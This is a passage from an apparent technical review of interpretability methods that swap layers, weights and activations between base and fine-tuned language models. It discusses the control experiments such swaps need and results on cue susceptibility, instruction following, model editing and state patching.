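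It is clearer that the reader layers do not carry the difference in Tulu. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues multiplied attention to the cue by a constant, chosen so that one checkpoint's readers attended to the hinted letter as often as the other's. Scaling attention in the middle band moved 97 and 99 percent of the gap, while scaling it in the reader layers moved only 6 and 3 percent, even though it adjusted the readers' attention just as precisely.

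The controls for this experiment were uninformative for a different reason. In the random layers, no available constant brought the readers' attention close to the target, and the control sets closed at most 43 percent of the difference in attention. A control is a fair comparison only if it achieves the same manipulation as the real intervention. These controls did not, so they could not be expected to change the behaviour much, and their low scores provide little evidence on whether the middle band is special.

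### Controls for a layer swap

No single sham swap is enough, because a hybrid can change its behaviour for several unrelated reasons:

| Control | False conclusion | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a layer with an identical copy | The layer carries the behaviour | The swapping code altered the network |
| Swap an equal number of random layers | This depth is special | Many other layers would have had the same effect |
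| Change the layer by an equal amount in a random direction | What training changed in the layer matters | Any disturbance of that size has this effect |
| Use a donor trained on something unrelated | The layer carries this particular behaviour | Any further training would have moved the measure |
| Swap in both directions | The layer is unimportant, or the behaviour cannot do without it | The layer needs a partner, or another layer can replace it |
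| Test unrelated abilities | The swap removed the behaviour | The swap damaged the whole network |
| Fix the rules in advance and test on held-out items | This band carries the behaviour | It was the luckiest of many bands on those items |

**Swapping a layer with itself.** Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, used four versions of this control in activation patching: adding a vector of zeros, applying a patch that returns its input, replacing an activation with itself, and replacing it with a saved copy of itself. All 1,344 of these patches had exactly zero effect. The saved copy also catches mistakes in storing and reloading activations. In a smaller check by Gupta and colleagues, a checkpoint given its own patterns matched its original outputs to four decimal places on one prompt.

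**Random layers.** Tulu's layer 17 shows why a few random sets are not enough. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), the damage from deleting six random layers also varied widely, because some sets included critical early layers. With m random sets, a band that is no different from them has a 1/(m + 1) chance of scoring highest, which is one in three with two sets and about 5 percent with 20.

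The control layers should also be arranged like the layers being tested. Random sets are mostly scattered through the network, whereas a band consists of neighbours. Earlier experiments found that patching neighbours together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Gupta and colleagues used random bands in a related test, where a user challenges a correct answer and the model may withdraw it. In layers 10 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, blocking attention to the challenge and to the reply that followed cut the withdrawal rate from 37 percent to zero. Blocking it in random bands of six layers left the rate at 36 percent. Random bands would have been a stricter control for the pattern swap too.

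**A random change of equal size** is usually an easy control to pass, as the image-classifier experiments showed. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) measured how late a network settles on its prediction. Moving late layers between pretrained and instruction-tuned models changed this measure by 0.327, while a matched random disturbance changed it by 0.003. The paper notes that this rules out only the simplest size-based explanation. The control may be even weaker for small updates. Reinforcement learning changed Tulu-3-8B's weights by only about 0.07 percent of their size, and random noise that small would probably do almost nothing.

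More realistic controls often have much larger effects than random vectors. Shan computed how a model's activations differ between finding the next number and finding the previous one, then added this difference to its activations on a prompt asking for the next letter. This moved the model 55 percent of the way towards the previous letter. Random vectors of the same length moved it about 3 percent of the way, but the difference for a wrong operation moved it 29 percent. About half of the effect was therefore not specific to the operation, which random vectors alone would not have shown.

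Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) found a similar pattern in *Confidence Without Cause*. They switched off four attention heads in a model whose confidence in correct physics answers fell when irrelevant details changed. On their scale, 1 means the fall disappears. Switching off the heads overshot this, scoring 1.87, while random disturbances of equal size scored 0.02. Switching off the same heads in another layer scored 0.37, and inserting activations from a problem whose irrelevant details did not affect the model scored 0.59.

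Taking random directions from real activations can make them more realistic. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) took the difference between two real activations and removed the studied direction from it. The studied direction's effect was 18 times that of the best such control in Qwen, but only 2.9 times in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo.

Any control needs several draws. In *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026), adding a random direction at eight layers of a model that answers questions about images seemed to raise its accuracy to 0.467. Two more random directions of the same strength gave 0.273 and 0.417. With only the first draw, the researchers might have mistaken chance for a real effect.

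*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how convincing a result can look before it is checked against an unrelated donor. One attention head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed important for adding and subtracting clock times, because switching it off harmed the answers and restoring its activations at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, as it would if the head carried the instruction to add. But when the activations came from another subtraction prompt, the corresponding rise was 1.338. Wrong answers that matched neither operation also became more likely. The head was carrying general information about the prompt, and the repair did not show what that information was.

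A layer swap has the same problem if the only donor is the network that shows the behaviour. The controls in the pattern swap all varied the layers but kept the same two checkpoints. A stricter test would train the earlier Tulu checkpoint for just as long on a different reward, choose a run that leaves susceptibility unchanged, and use its patterns in the middle band. If those patterns raised susceptibility as much as the real donor's did, the effect would come from mixing two checkpoints and would not explain the difference between the original two.

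The middle band's removal and insertion scores differ by only 0.01 in each model. This makes it unlikely that the band works only in combination with changed layers elsewhere, or that another part of the network fully duplicates its effect.

The perfect score on plain questions is some evidence that the swap preserved unrelated abilities, but the test is narrow because it uses the same multiple-choice questions without their cues. Mishra and colleagues tested 40 held-out groups of physics problems, with a tolerance of 5 percent set in advance, and accuracy rose from 0.700 to 0.713. Neither check would detect a hybrid that had become worse at writing long answers.

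**Held-out items and rules fixed in advance**

Shan defined 36 possible transfers between operations and symbols, then tested them on two separate sets of data under the same rules. Five passed on the first set and three on the second, but only one passed on both. Of the four that passed only on the first set, two failed the causal test on the second. The other two were not given that test because the model no longer performed the underlying task accurately enough.

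Gupta and colleagues tested the middle band on two new kinds of cue: an argument for a wrong option, and a misleading pattern in example questions. Three of the four combinations of model and cue had a measurable gap, and the swap moved 48 to 78 percent of it. They had required two random controls to both stay below 0.3, but one in Tulu reached 0.47. After that failure, they relaxed the rule to require only 90 percent of controls to stay below 0.3 and ran 48 new ones. Of these, 45 stayed below 0.3, which met the new rule but would have failed the original. The transfer to new cues is therefore well supported, but its specificity to the middle band is less certain in Tulu.

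They list 13 preset rules that their experiments did not meet, and without that list a reader could not make this assessment. They recorded the rules in their own project log, which has no external timestamps. Publishing the rules before running the experiments would be stronger evidence that nobody adjusted them afterwards.

### Swaps that have no effect

A swap that leaves behaviour unchanged needs a positive control, meaning a similar swap that does change it. Besides exchanging patterns, Gupta and colleagues copied some of the base model's weights for the readers and writers into a post-trained Tulu model. The model still chose the hinted option on 81 to 82 percent of the prompts with cues, compared with 80 percent before the copying. They took this as evidence that post-training had not put the difference into those weights.

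For the positive control, they copied the feed-forward parts of the first two layers from the supervised fine-tuned model into the base model. The share of hinted answers rose from 21 to 57 percent, so copying weights can change the behaviour. But accuracy on the plain questions also rose, from 3 to 22 percent, so much of the change may have come from the model gaining the ability to answer in chat format at all. The control shows that the code and the measure work, but not that the experiment could detect a small change in a few heads. Quirke found a similar limit. A known task vector raised success from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task.

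### Whether a layer fits its new network

A layer that carries the behaviour can still fail in a swap if the layers around it cannot use its output. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, studied this problem at the point where the transplanted part passes its output to the receiving network. Han disturbed selected layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B by varying amounts and transplanted them into intact copies of the model. Han counted a transplant as successful if perplexity less than doubled, and 64 percent of the 135 transplants succeeded.

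To compare the representations at the seam, Han used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let H be a table with one row of activations for each test input, centred so that every column averages zero. For two networks A and B:

K = H H^T

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

Each entry of K measures how similar the network's representations of two inputs are, and ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA is 1 when the pattern of similarities is the same in both networks. It predicted transplant success fairly well. A randomly chosen successful transplant had a higher CKA than a randomly chosen failure 79 percent of the time. Transplants with low CKA almost always failed.

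Transplants of layers 20 and 21, out of 24, failed even when CKA was almost exactly 1. Han attributes the failures to layers near the output turning small mismatches into large changes in the prediction. If so, a late layer could have a large effect in a swap only because the network is more sensitive there, so its controls should come from a similar depth.

CKA also does not detect the coordinate mismatch described earlier, because rotating all the activations leaves K unchanged. When Han rotated the activations of one layer at random, CKA stayed at 1. In another experiment, Han replaced the weights in some of the model's middle layers with random ones and retrained the model to match the original's internal representations. CKA reached about 0.99, but perplexity remained 100 to 10,000 times the original's.

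For two checkpoints of the same model, it makes more sense to compare the activations directly, without allowing a rotation:

relative mismatch = ‖H_A − H_B‖ / ‖H_A‖

A large value means the receiving layers may receive unfamiliar inputs, though some mismatch is unavoidable if the behaviour itself changes the activations. Han's donors were artificially disturbed copies of one small model, so the success rates may not carry over to trained checkpoints. Laubrock tests the fit more directly by measuring how well the hybrid predicts ordinary text.

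## Instruction following: swapped weights and swapped activations point to different layers

The pattern swaps between Tulu checkpoints showed where a difference in attention affected the answer, but training could have caused that difference by changing weights in earlier layers. To address this, Sun and colleagues swapped both the weights and the activations of the same components and scored the two swaps the same way. They compared models that differ in how well they follow instructions. Weight swaps pointed mainly to feed-forward neurons in the early layers, while activation swaps pointed to attention heads in the middle layers.

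### A direction in place of a behaviour

Sun and colleagues paired the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. They took the instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of rules that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters, using no commas or giving the answer a title. They measured whether the residual stream contained a signal associated with the instruction, because a model has to follow such a rule throughout its answer and they considered the probability of a single token too narrow a measure.

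To find that signal, they ran the tuned model on several hundred pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included the instruction. At a fixed token position, they computed the average difference after each layer:

v_l = average of [z_l(with the instruction) − z_l(without it)]

They then added each v_l to the base model's stream and kept the direction v that restored the most instruction following. The best layer was 17 in the 3B model (28 layers), 20 in the 8B model (32 layers) and 27 in the 13B model (40 layers). With v added, the base models followed the instructions nearly as well as the tuned ones, and sometimes slightly better. The direction can therefore cause the behaviour and is not merely correlated with it.

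The yardstick F is the similarity between v and a model's stream at that layer and position. Each component c gets two scores:

E_w(c) = average of [F(base model with c's tuned weights) − F(base model)] / [F(tuned model) − F(base model)]

E_a(c) = average of [F(base model with c's tuned activation) − F(base model)] / [F(tuned model) − F(base model)]

Both are insertion scores, with F in place of the behaviour B. The first uses a weight swap and the second an output patch, and both models run on the same prompt. A component is either an attention head or a single feed-forward neuron. A neuron consists of the weights that control when it is active and those that control what it adds to the stream. Components above the yardstick's layer cannot affect the yardstick, so for those Sun and colleagues measured how close a swap brought the base model's next-token probabilities to the tuned model's.

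### The gradient shortcut

The 3B model has 672 heads and about 229,000 neurons. To avoid swapping every neuron separately, Sun and colleagues use the gradient-based shortcut mentioned earlier:

F(base model with c's tuned weights) − F(base model) ≈ sum over the weights p in c of Δθ_p · ∂F/∂θ_p

Here Δθ_p is how much instruction tuning changed weight p. One backward pass through the base model gives all the slopes ∂F/∂θ_p at once. The researchers compared the shortcut with exact swaps by counting how many of the 20 highest-scoring heads and 1,000 highest-scoring neurons the two methods shared:

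| Model | Heads: exact swaps | Heads: shortcut | Top 20 shared | Neurons: exact swaps | Neurons: shortcut | Top 1,000 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 minutes | 4 seconds | 66% | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 minutes | 5 seconds | 67.5% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 52 minutes | 16 seconds | 66% | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

Two random lists of 1,000 neurons from the 13B model would share only about two, so the shortcut clearly does better than chance. But the slope describes the effect of a very small change to the weights, so it can misjudge a neuron whose effect appears only after a larger change.

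This affects the main result because, despite the general procedure described earlier, the neuron rankings in the analysis come directly from the shortcut, as Sun and colleagues explain in their appendix. They ran exact single-neuron swaps only in a limited set of cases, to compare the methods. The claim that early neurons matter most is therefore less secure in the two larger models, unless the later tests on groups of neurons support it.

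### Why the two scores differ

A small example shows how one mechanism can produce both results. Suppose instruction tuning changes ten early neurons so that each adds 0.1 to the stream when the prompt asks for capital letters. In the base model, they add nothing. A head in a middle layer multiplies their total by 0.8 in the base model and by 1.0 in the tuned model, then writes the result along v. If F is simply the amount written, it takes these values:

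| Network | F |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0 |
| Base model with one neuron's tuned weights | 0.08 |
| Base model with all ten neurons' tuned weights | 0.8 |
| Base model with the head's tuned weights | 0 |
| Base model with the head's tuned activation | 1 |
| Tuned model with the head switched off | 0 |
| Tuned model | 1 |

The head's E_a is 1 because its output already includes what the neurons computed. Its E_w is 0 because its weights have nothing to pass on in the base model, but switching the head off still destroys the behaviour.

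Some of the difference in depth should appear in almost any pair of models. If a component receives the same input in both models, copying its output gives the same result as copying all its weights. Inputs are nearly the same in the earliest layers and differ more in later ones, as the effects of changed weights accumulate. A later component's E_a therefore includes more of the effects of earlier layers. Comparing the results with those from an unrelated fine-tuned model would show how much of the shift is specific to instruction following.

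The weight swap can also understate the heads' contribution, because it leaves out their key and value matrices. If tuning changed what a head copies through its value matrix, the change would contribute to E_a but not to E_w.

### Removing and restoring the components

Sun and colleagues tested the two lists by removing components from the tuned model and restoring tuned components in the base model. On the capital-letters task in the 3B model, removing a few of the heads with the highest E_a sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little. Removing the early neurons with the highest weight scores reduced performance even more, and restoring them recovered much more. Above the yardstick's layer, restoring heads again had little effect, whereas neurons were both necessary and largely sufficient.

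They propose that the behaviour develops in three stages. It starts in early neurons, which respond to the instruction and write a signal into the residual stream. Heads in the middle layers then aggregate this signal and pass it on, and later neurons carry out the instruction by changing the words the model produces.

Several other results fit this account. The important heads in the tuned model attend much more to the instruction than random heads or the same heads in the base model do. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one task, performance usually improved most on that task, so the effect depends on which tuned neurons are restored. Removal and restoration followed the same pattern on the title task in all three Llama models.

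They also tested Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, but combined components from all depths, so those tests support the contrast between neurons and heads, not the order of the stages. The contrast is partly due to the number of weights restored. They restored equal percentages of heads and neurons, from 1 to 5 percent, but in the 3B model, 5 percent of the neurons contain about four times as many weights as the swapped parts of 5 percent of the heads. Comparing neurons chosen by E_w with the same number chosen by E_a avoids this problem.

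Sun and colleagues also traced the signal backwards from the 20 heads with the highest activation scores. For each head, they found the 200 neurons whose weight changes most supported its contribution to F. On average, 34 to 37 percent of these neurons were also among those selected by weight score. However, this overlap is partly built into the calculation. A neuron's shortcut score adds up its influence on F through every route, and the tracing score measures its influence through the input to one head, so neurons that score high on one will tend to score high on the other.

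### Limits of the yardstick

Only six IFEval tasks gave a direction strong enough to use. In these tasks, changing the stream along a single direction in the middle or later layers is enough to restore the behaviour, so the sample would exclude any instruction that the model follows by some other route.

F also measures resemblance to the tuned model's internal state, and a swap could raise that resemblance without making the model follow the instruction. If the similarity is the cosine similarity between the stream and v, as is usual, it also rises when a swap merely shrinks the parts of the stream unrelated to v. Sun and colleagues checked F against next-token probabilities in the 8B model on the capital-letters task, and both measures picked out nearly the same components. But the next-token measure also scores resemblance to the tuned model. Accuracy on IFEval is stronger evidence. Restoring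 5 percent of the components recovered a substantial part of the gain from tuning, and components chosen by weight scores worked better than those chosen by activation scores.

The early neurons also act only collectively. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small group could make performance collapse abruptly. Ranking neurons by individual effect can miss such neurons, so the "source" is a large group whose exact members remain uncertain. The later neurons' effects were more additive, so individual scores are probably a better guide there.

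### Base weights restored in three model families

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested layer swaps on another kind of instruction following. A model writes a short text that must have a set number of words and include certain phrases. A program then reports exactly what is wrong, for example that the text is ten words too long, and the model can revise it up to eight times. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using the same input format within each pair.

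The base models already contained some information about whether the text was too long or too short. A simple classifier that read the final layer at the end of the prompt correctly classified the text in 81 to 94 percent of cases. Yet in a test on 96 fixed drafts, the base Llama model changed the length in the right direction only 25 percent of the time. Tuning seems to have done more to improve how the model uses this information than to add it.

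To test removal, Jiang and colleagues put base weights into bands of the tuned model. As controls, they used a sham swap that copied the tuned model's own weights and a swap of scattered layers with the same number of parameters. They chose the most promising bands on one set of cases and tested them on new ones. In Llama, these were layers 8 to 15 (layers are numbered from 0) and the final output weights, and base weights in either place lowered success on 360 new cases. In Qwen, they were layers 0 to 8 and 9 to 17. With base weights in these bands, the share of edits that worsened the length error on new drafts rose by 62 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Gemma's bands were in the upper half of the network.

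For the insertion direction, they put tuned weights into the base models. Gemma shows most clearly how much the two directions can differ. The scores below use the formulas from earlier and are approximate, because the removal results come from 480 cases and the insertion results from 120:

| Gemma layers | Success after removal (tuned model: 32.5%) | Removal score | Success after insertion (base model: 1 of 120) | Insertion score |
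|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 30 | 2.7% | 0.94 | 8 of 120 | 0.18 |
| 31 to 41 | 9.6% | 0.72 | 2 of 120 | 0.03 |

Neither band transferred much of the behaviour, although the removal scores alone would suggest that each accounts for most of it. This resembles the earlier pattern in which several parts are all needed. Damage may also explain some of the removal effect, and the sham swap can't rule this out. After the removals, the final texts missed the required length by an extra 81 and 119 words on average, and Jiang and colleagues warn that such broad disruption makes it hard to assign functions to particular layers.

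Adding the tuned output weights to layers 21 to 30 raised the number of successes in Gemma to 11 of 120, compared with 3 for scattered layers plus the output weights. With so few successes, that difference is borderline, and the confirmation on new cases was incomplete. In Qwen, inserting either band together with the output weights made the base model worse, and the share of edits that increased the error rose by 28 and 31 percentage points.

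In Llama, inserting layers 8 to 15 raised the share of edits in the right direction from 25 to 59 percent, and adding the output weights raised it to 81 percent. But the sizes of the edits became slightly less accurate, and only 10 of 120 attempts succeeded, whereas the intact tuned model succeeds on about 79 percent of such tasks. Anyone who measured only the direction of the edits would have concluded that the swap transferred most of the ability.

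Jiang and colleagues also copied activations between the models, replacing the whole stream at the tokens of the feedback message (a state patch, covered in the next section). Copying from the tuned Llama model into the base model raised the share of edits in the right direction by 21 to 29 points, depending on the layers and the size of the error, but again made the sizes of the edits less accurate. None of the activation swaps in the three families met the criteria for a successful transfer. The base model still wrote the revision with its own weights, so these failures do not show that the copied states were irrelevant.

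The results do not suggest a common depth for instruction following. Sun and colleagues also studied Llama 3.1 8B and found the source for capital letters in early neurons, but the bands selected for text revision in that model did not include the first eight layers. These findings are compatible because the tasks and units differ, but they mean that the source for capital letters is weak evidence about where another instruction-following ability comes from.

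### Whether a located layer is the best one to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a behaviour in a layer is a good reason to edit that layer. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's embedding, which made the model lose the answer. They then restored the original feed-forward activations in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Separately, they used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, trying the edit at nine layers.

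The layers that restored a fact were not the best places to change it. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the restoration effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the restoration effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

The edits had an average success score above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for anything else to explain. Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects poor results at that layer. But the high scores support the practical conclusion that this kind of edit works at almost any layer, so it does not depend on finding where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues also tried a version that closely matched the localisation test, in which the edit had to bring back the right answer despite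 the noise. The restoration effect then predicted success to some extent, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

An edit can work without changing the original source, because many layers can write something into the residual stream that later layers will use. The experiment also located activations, whereas ROME changes weights. The distinction that Sun and colleagues draw might therefore explain part of the mismatch, since a place where restored activations bring back an answer may only relay it. Their weight scores did predict better which components to copy into the base model, but those scores measure the effect of copying weights, so this result doesn't show where to train new ones.

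Later work suggests that the best place to edit depends on the aim. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) compared many locations. Edits in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, generalised best, while edits in later layers did the least damage to the model's other abilities. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by activation tracing with always editing the last three layers in Gemma 3. Tracing scored less than half a point higher on the three main measures. It scored four points higher on a finer test of generalisation, but more than two points lower on a finer test of whether unrelated answers stayed the same.

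Localisation may be more useful for removing an ability than for rewriting a fact. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off selected attention heads can remove particular capabilities. But *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested four localisation methods and found that none clearly did better than untargeted edits or randomly chosen sites. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), training can change which components matter, so a location found before an edit may be out of date afterwards. Most editing research concerns facts, and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that findings about location from such research may not apply to other kinds of learning.

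Sun and colleagues put their scores to practical use by merging models. They took three models fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B for programming, mathematics and following instructions. For each head and neuron, they gave model k the weight

α_k(c) = max(s_k(c), 0) / [sum over all the models m of max(s_m(c), 0)]

where s_k(c) is the component's score in model k. If only one model has a positive score, the merged model takes that component entirely from it. If none does, all the models get equal weight. The table compares this method with the best of six others on the average of six benchmarks, and then on the average without IFEval:

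| Models merged | Best other method, six tests | Component scores, six tests | Best other method, without IFEval | Component scores, without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and instructions | 34.5 | 37.8 | 34.8 | 34.5 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 36.7 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| Programming and mathematics | 33.7 | 33.2 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| All three | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 36.9 |

The component scores gave the best overall average in three of the four combinations, but only because of IFEval. Without IFEval, another method does slightly better in every combination. The six tasks in the localisation experiments also came from IFEval, so the scores may help with those instructions in particular.

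Even on IFEval, selecting components from different models evidently did more than preserve an existing ability. The merged programming and instruction model scored 54.0, while its two source models scored 23.6 and 35.5, and a plain average of their weights scored 40.3. A useful control would shuffle the components' scores within each depth before merging. If the shuffled version did as well, the gain would come from mixing the models unevenly, and the particular heads and neurons would not matter.

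## Swapping the residual stream itself

Sun and colleagues copied the outputs of single heads and neurons from one network into another. A state patch copies far more, because the residual stream at any depth contains the embedding and everything the layers up to that depth have written. State patching is therefore a good test of whether one network's later layers can use the other network's states. Researchers sometimes also use it to find the layer that produced a behaviour, but it is poorly suited to that.

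### Why the curve is cumulative

As noted earlier, a state patch after layer l at every token position gives the same result as a hybrid whose embedding and first l layers come from the donor. Its insertion score is therefore

S(l) = [B(first l layers trained) − B(none)] / [B(all) − B(none)]

Moving the patch one layer deeper adds a trained layer to the hybrid and keeps those below it, so S(l) measures the joint effect of layers 1 to l. If the two networks share their embedding, final normalisation and unembedding, S(l) has to start at 0 and end at 1, whichever layers produce the behaviour.

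Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 0, and its final value is the amount of the behaviour. Layer 1 writes the signal by adding 1 in the trained network, but adds nothing in the weakened copy. Layer 2 passes the signal on by adding a copy of whatever it receives. Layer 3 reads the result and adds three times that amount. Layers 2 and 3 are identical in the two networks.

| Layer | Trained stream after this layer | Weakened stream after this layer | Weight swap of this layer: insertion score | State patch after this layer: insertion score |
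|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping weights identifies only layer 1. Patching the state works equally well after layer 1 or layer 2, because the signal is already in the stream by then. Output patches, discussed in the last section, would also credit layers 2 and 3, with scores of 0.5 and 0.75. In a real experiment, noise would break the tie between layers 1 and 2, and someone who took the best patching depth as the source could easily choose layer 2.

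It is better to look at where the curve rises. Here it rises by 1 at layer 1 and then stays flat, which matches the weight swap. But the rise at a layer still depends on the layers below it. Suppose layer 3 also differs between the two networks, and adds nothing in the weakened copy. The state patch then scores 0.25 after layer 1 or layer 2, and 1 after layer 3, a rise of 0.75. Swapping only layer 3's weights would score 0, because the weakened copy's layer 1 doesn't produce the input that layer 3 needs.

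Patching between two prompts in a single model makes the curve even less informative. Both runs use the same weights, so once a patch has overwritten the stream at every position, the rest of the run must match the donor's. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data and found about 100 percent recovery at every layer, as expected. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) finds the layer whose patch changes a sentiment score most and treats that layer as the place where the signal is most concentrated. If the patch covers every position, all depths should have the same effect, and the maximum is only rounding error. If it covers only some positions, the maximum shows when those positions hold the most useful information, which may be long after the layer that computed it.

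### Fine-tuning an existing circuit

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, the 2024 study of object tracking mentioned earlier, was an early example of patching between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. Prakash and colleagues described seven boxes, each containing one object, and asked the models what was in one of them. Llama-7B answered 66 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 14 percent for guessing among the seven objects. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic rather than object tracking, both reached 82 percent.

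A set of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B still scored 66 percent with all the other heads held at their average outputs. The same heads scored 73 and 72 percent in the two arithmetic models, while random sets of heads scored almost nothing. Some of these heads locate the right object in the description, others carry its position to the last token, and a final group uses that position to fetch the object.

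To find out which step had improved, they ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, the base model. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Copying those of the heads that carry the position also improved its accuracy substantially.

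The result is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit, but weaker evidence about which heads it changed. The fetching heads come last in the chain, like layer 3 in the example, so their outputs benefit from any improvement earlier in the chain. Prakash and colleagues suggest that extra heads in the fine-tuned models contributed, as well as better encoding in the shared heads. The circuits they found separately in the arithmetic models had about 175 heads. Moving only the fetching heads' weights into Llama-7B would have tested whether those heads had improved.

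Llama-7B could use the copied outputs, which suggests that the models had kept compatible coordinates. Zhou later tested this in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models by fitting a rotation between each pair's states on half of the prompts and correcting for it on the other half. The correction changed the average effect under study only from 1.609 to 1.615 logits.

### Following the difference from token to token

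A state patch can also cover only some token positions. A patch at one position stops working once attention has copied the relevant information to later positions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a Llama model does arithmetic with weekdays. Overwriting the stream at the token that names the starting day has no effect after about layer 17, which suggests that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. The answer still depends on the starting day after that, but the information is now at another position.

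Laubrock used such patches to compare the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, at 12 depths from layer 2 to layer 32. The first task was the one described earlier, telling human from AI writing in 238 textbook summaries. The measure was

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts this probability to units of the standard normal distribution. Fine-tuning lowered d′ from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus. The prompt began with an instruction, followed by the text, a question about it, and a cue for the answer.

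In OLMo 2, swapping the states at the text's tokens did not transfer the difference at any depth. Swapping the states after the text transferred all of it from layer 12 onwards. With the fine-tuned model's states in those positions, the base model fell to −0.50. At layers 6 to 10, swapping the states at the instruction before the text transferred 34 to 48 percent of the difference, about as much as swapping those after the text.

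In Apertus, swapping the text states transferred 22 to 46 percent of the difference into the base model at layers 2 to 12, and 30 to 64 percent into the fine-tuned model at layers 4 to 12. From layer 14 onwards, swapping them had no effect in either direction, and the positions after the text carried the difference.

Some hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models. When the Apertus base model received the fine-tuned states after the text at layer 12, its d′ fell to −0.48, far below the fine-tuned model's −0.04, giving an insertion score of about 1.9. The overshoots described earlier, from joining whole bands of layers, were also fairly common. Six of 18 Apertus hybrids and four of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids were reliably outside the original models' range, by up to 0.46 and 0.15 respectively. For example, eight base layers under the fine-tuned upper layers of Apertus scored 0.59,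 better than either original model. The percentages for this task are rough at best because the Apertus checkpoints differ by only 0.47.

Putting the base model's states at all positions into the fine-tuned Apertus at layers 24 to 32 raised d′ to between 0.24 and 0.37, short of the base model's 0.43. These deepest patches also show the effect of differences outside the layers, because the final normalisation and output matrix still came from the fine-tuned model.

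A second task had a much larger gap. The models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. On 100 pairs of statements, fine-tuning raised d′ from 0.34 to 3.09 in OLMo 2 and from −0.86 to 3.64 in Apertus, the highest value that 100 pairs allow. This table gives the share of the improvement that the OLMo 2 base model gained from the fine-tuned model's states:

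| Patch after layer | At the statement's tokens | At all tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

By layer 20, patching the statement's tokens transferred none of the improvement, while patching the last token alone transferred 89 percent. The improvement appeared mainly in the statement's representation around layer 12, then spread to later tokens. At layer 16, patching only the tokens after the statement would have transferred nearly all of the improvement, even though most of it had only just reached them. The two columns add up to more than 100 percent from layer 12 onwards, so the shares cannot be treated as separate contributions.

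The question came before the statement in this prompt, so the task might have affected how the model processed the statement. Laubrock therefore put the statement first. The statement's tokens still transferred 75 percent at layer 12, which means fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement in general. In Apertus, by contrast, the statement tokens never transferred more than 23 percent with the original prompt, while the tokens after the statement transferred 96 percent by layer 10.

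In two Gemma 3 models tested later, the tokens after the statement also carried the whole improvement from about the middle of the network onward. In the 12-billion-parameter model, these tokens transferred only 9 percent of the improvement at layer 16 of 48, where the instruction and question held 90 percent, but they transferred all of it at layer 20. These results are less certain because the Gemma base models rarely answered with either of the two expected words.

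Laubrock warns that a patch shows where the difference is at a given layer, but not which computation produced it. Swapping the statement's states at all layers up to a given depth at once would come closer to separating the two, but Laubrock did not test this.

### Base states in fine-tuned models

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models return to their earlier behaviour when they receive the earlier model's states. They ran both models on the same input and replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream after one layer with the earlier model's, at every prompt and answer token. They repeated this at different depths for six pairs of base and post-trained models, usually with 100 prompts per behaviour and an AI judge to label the answers.

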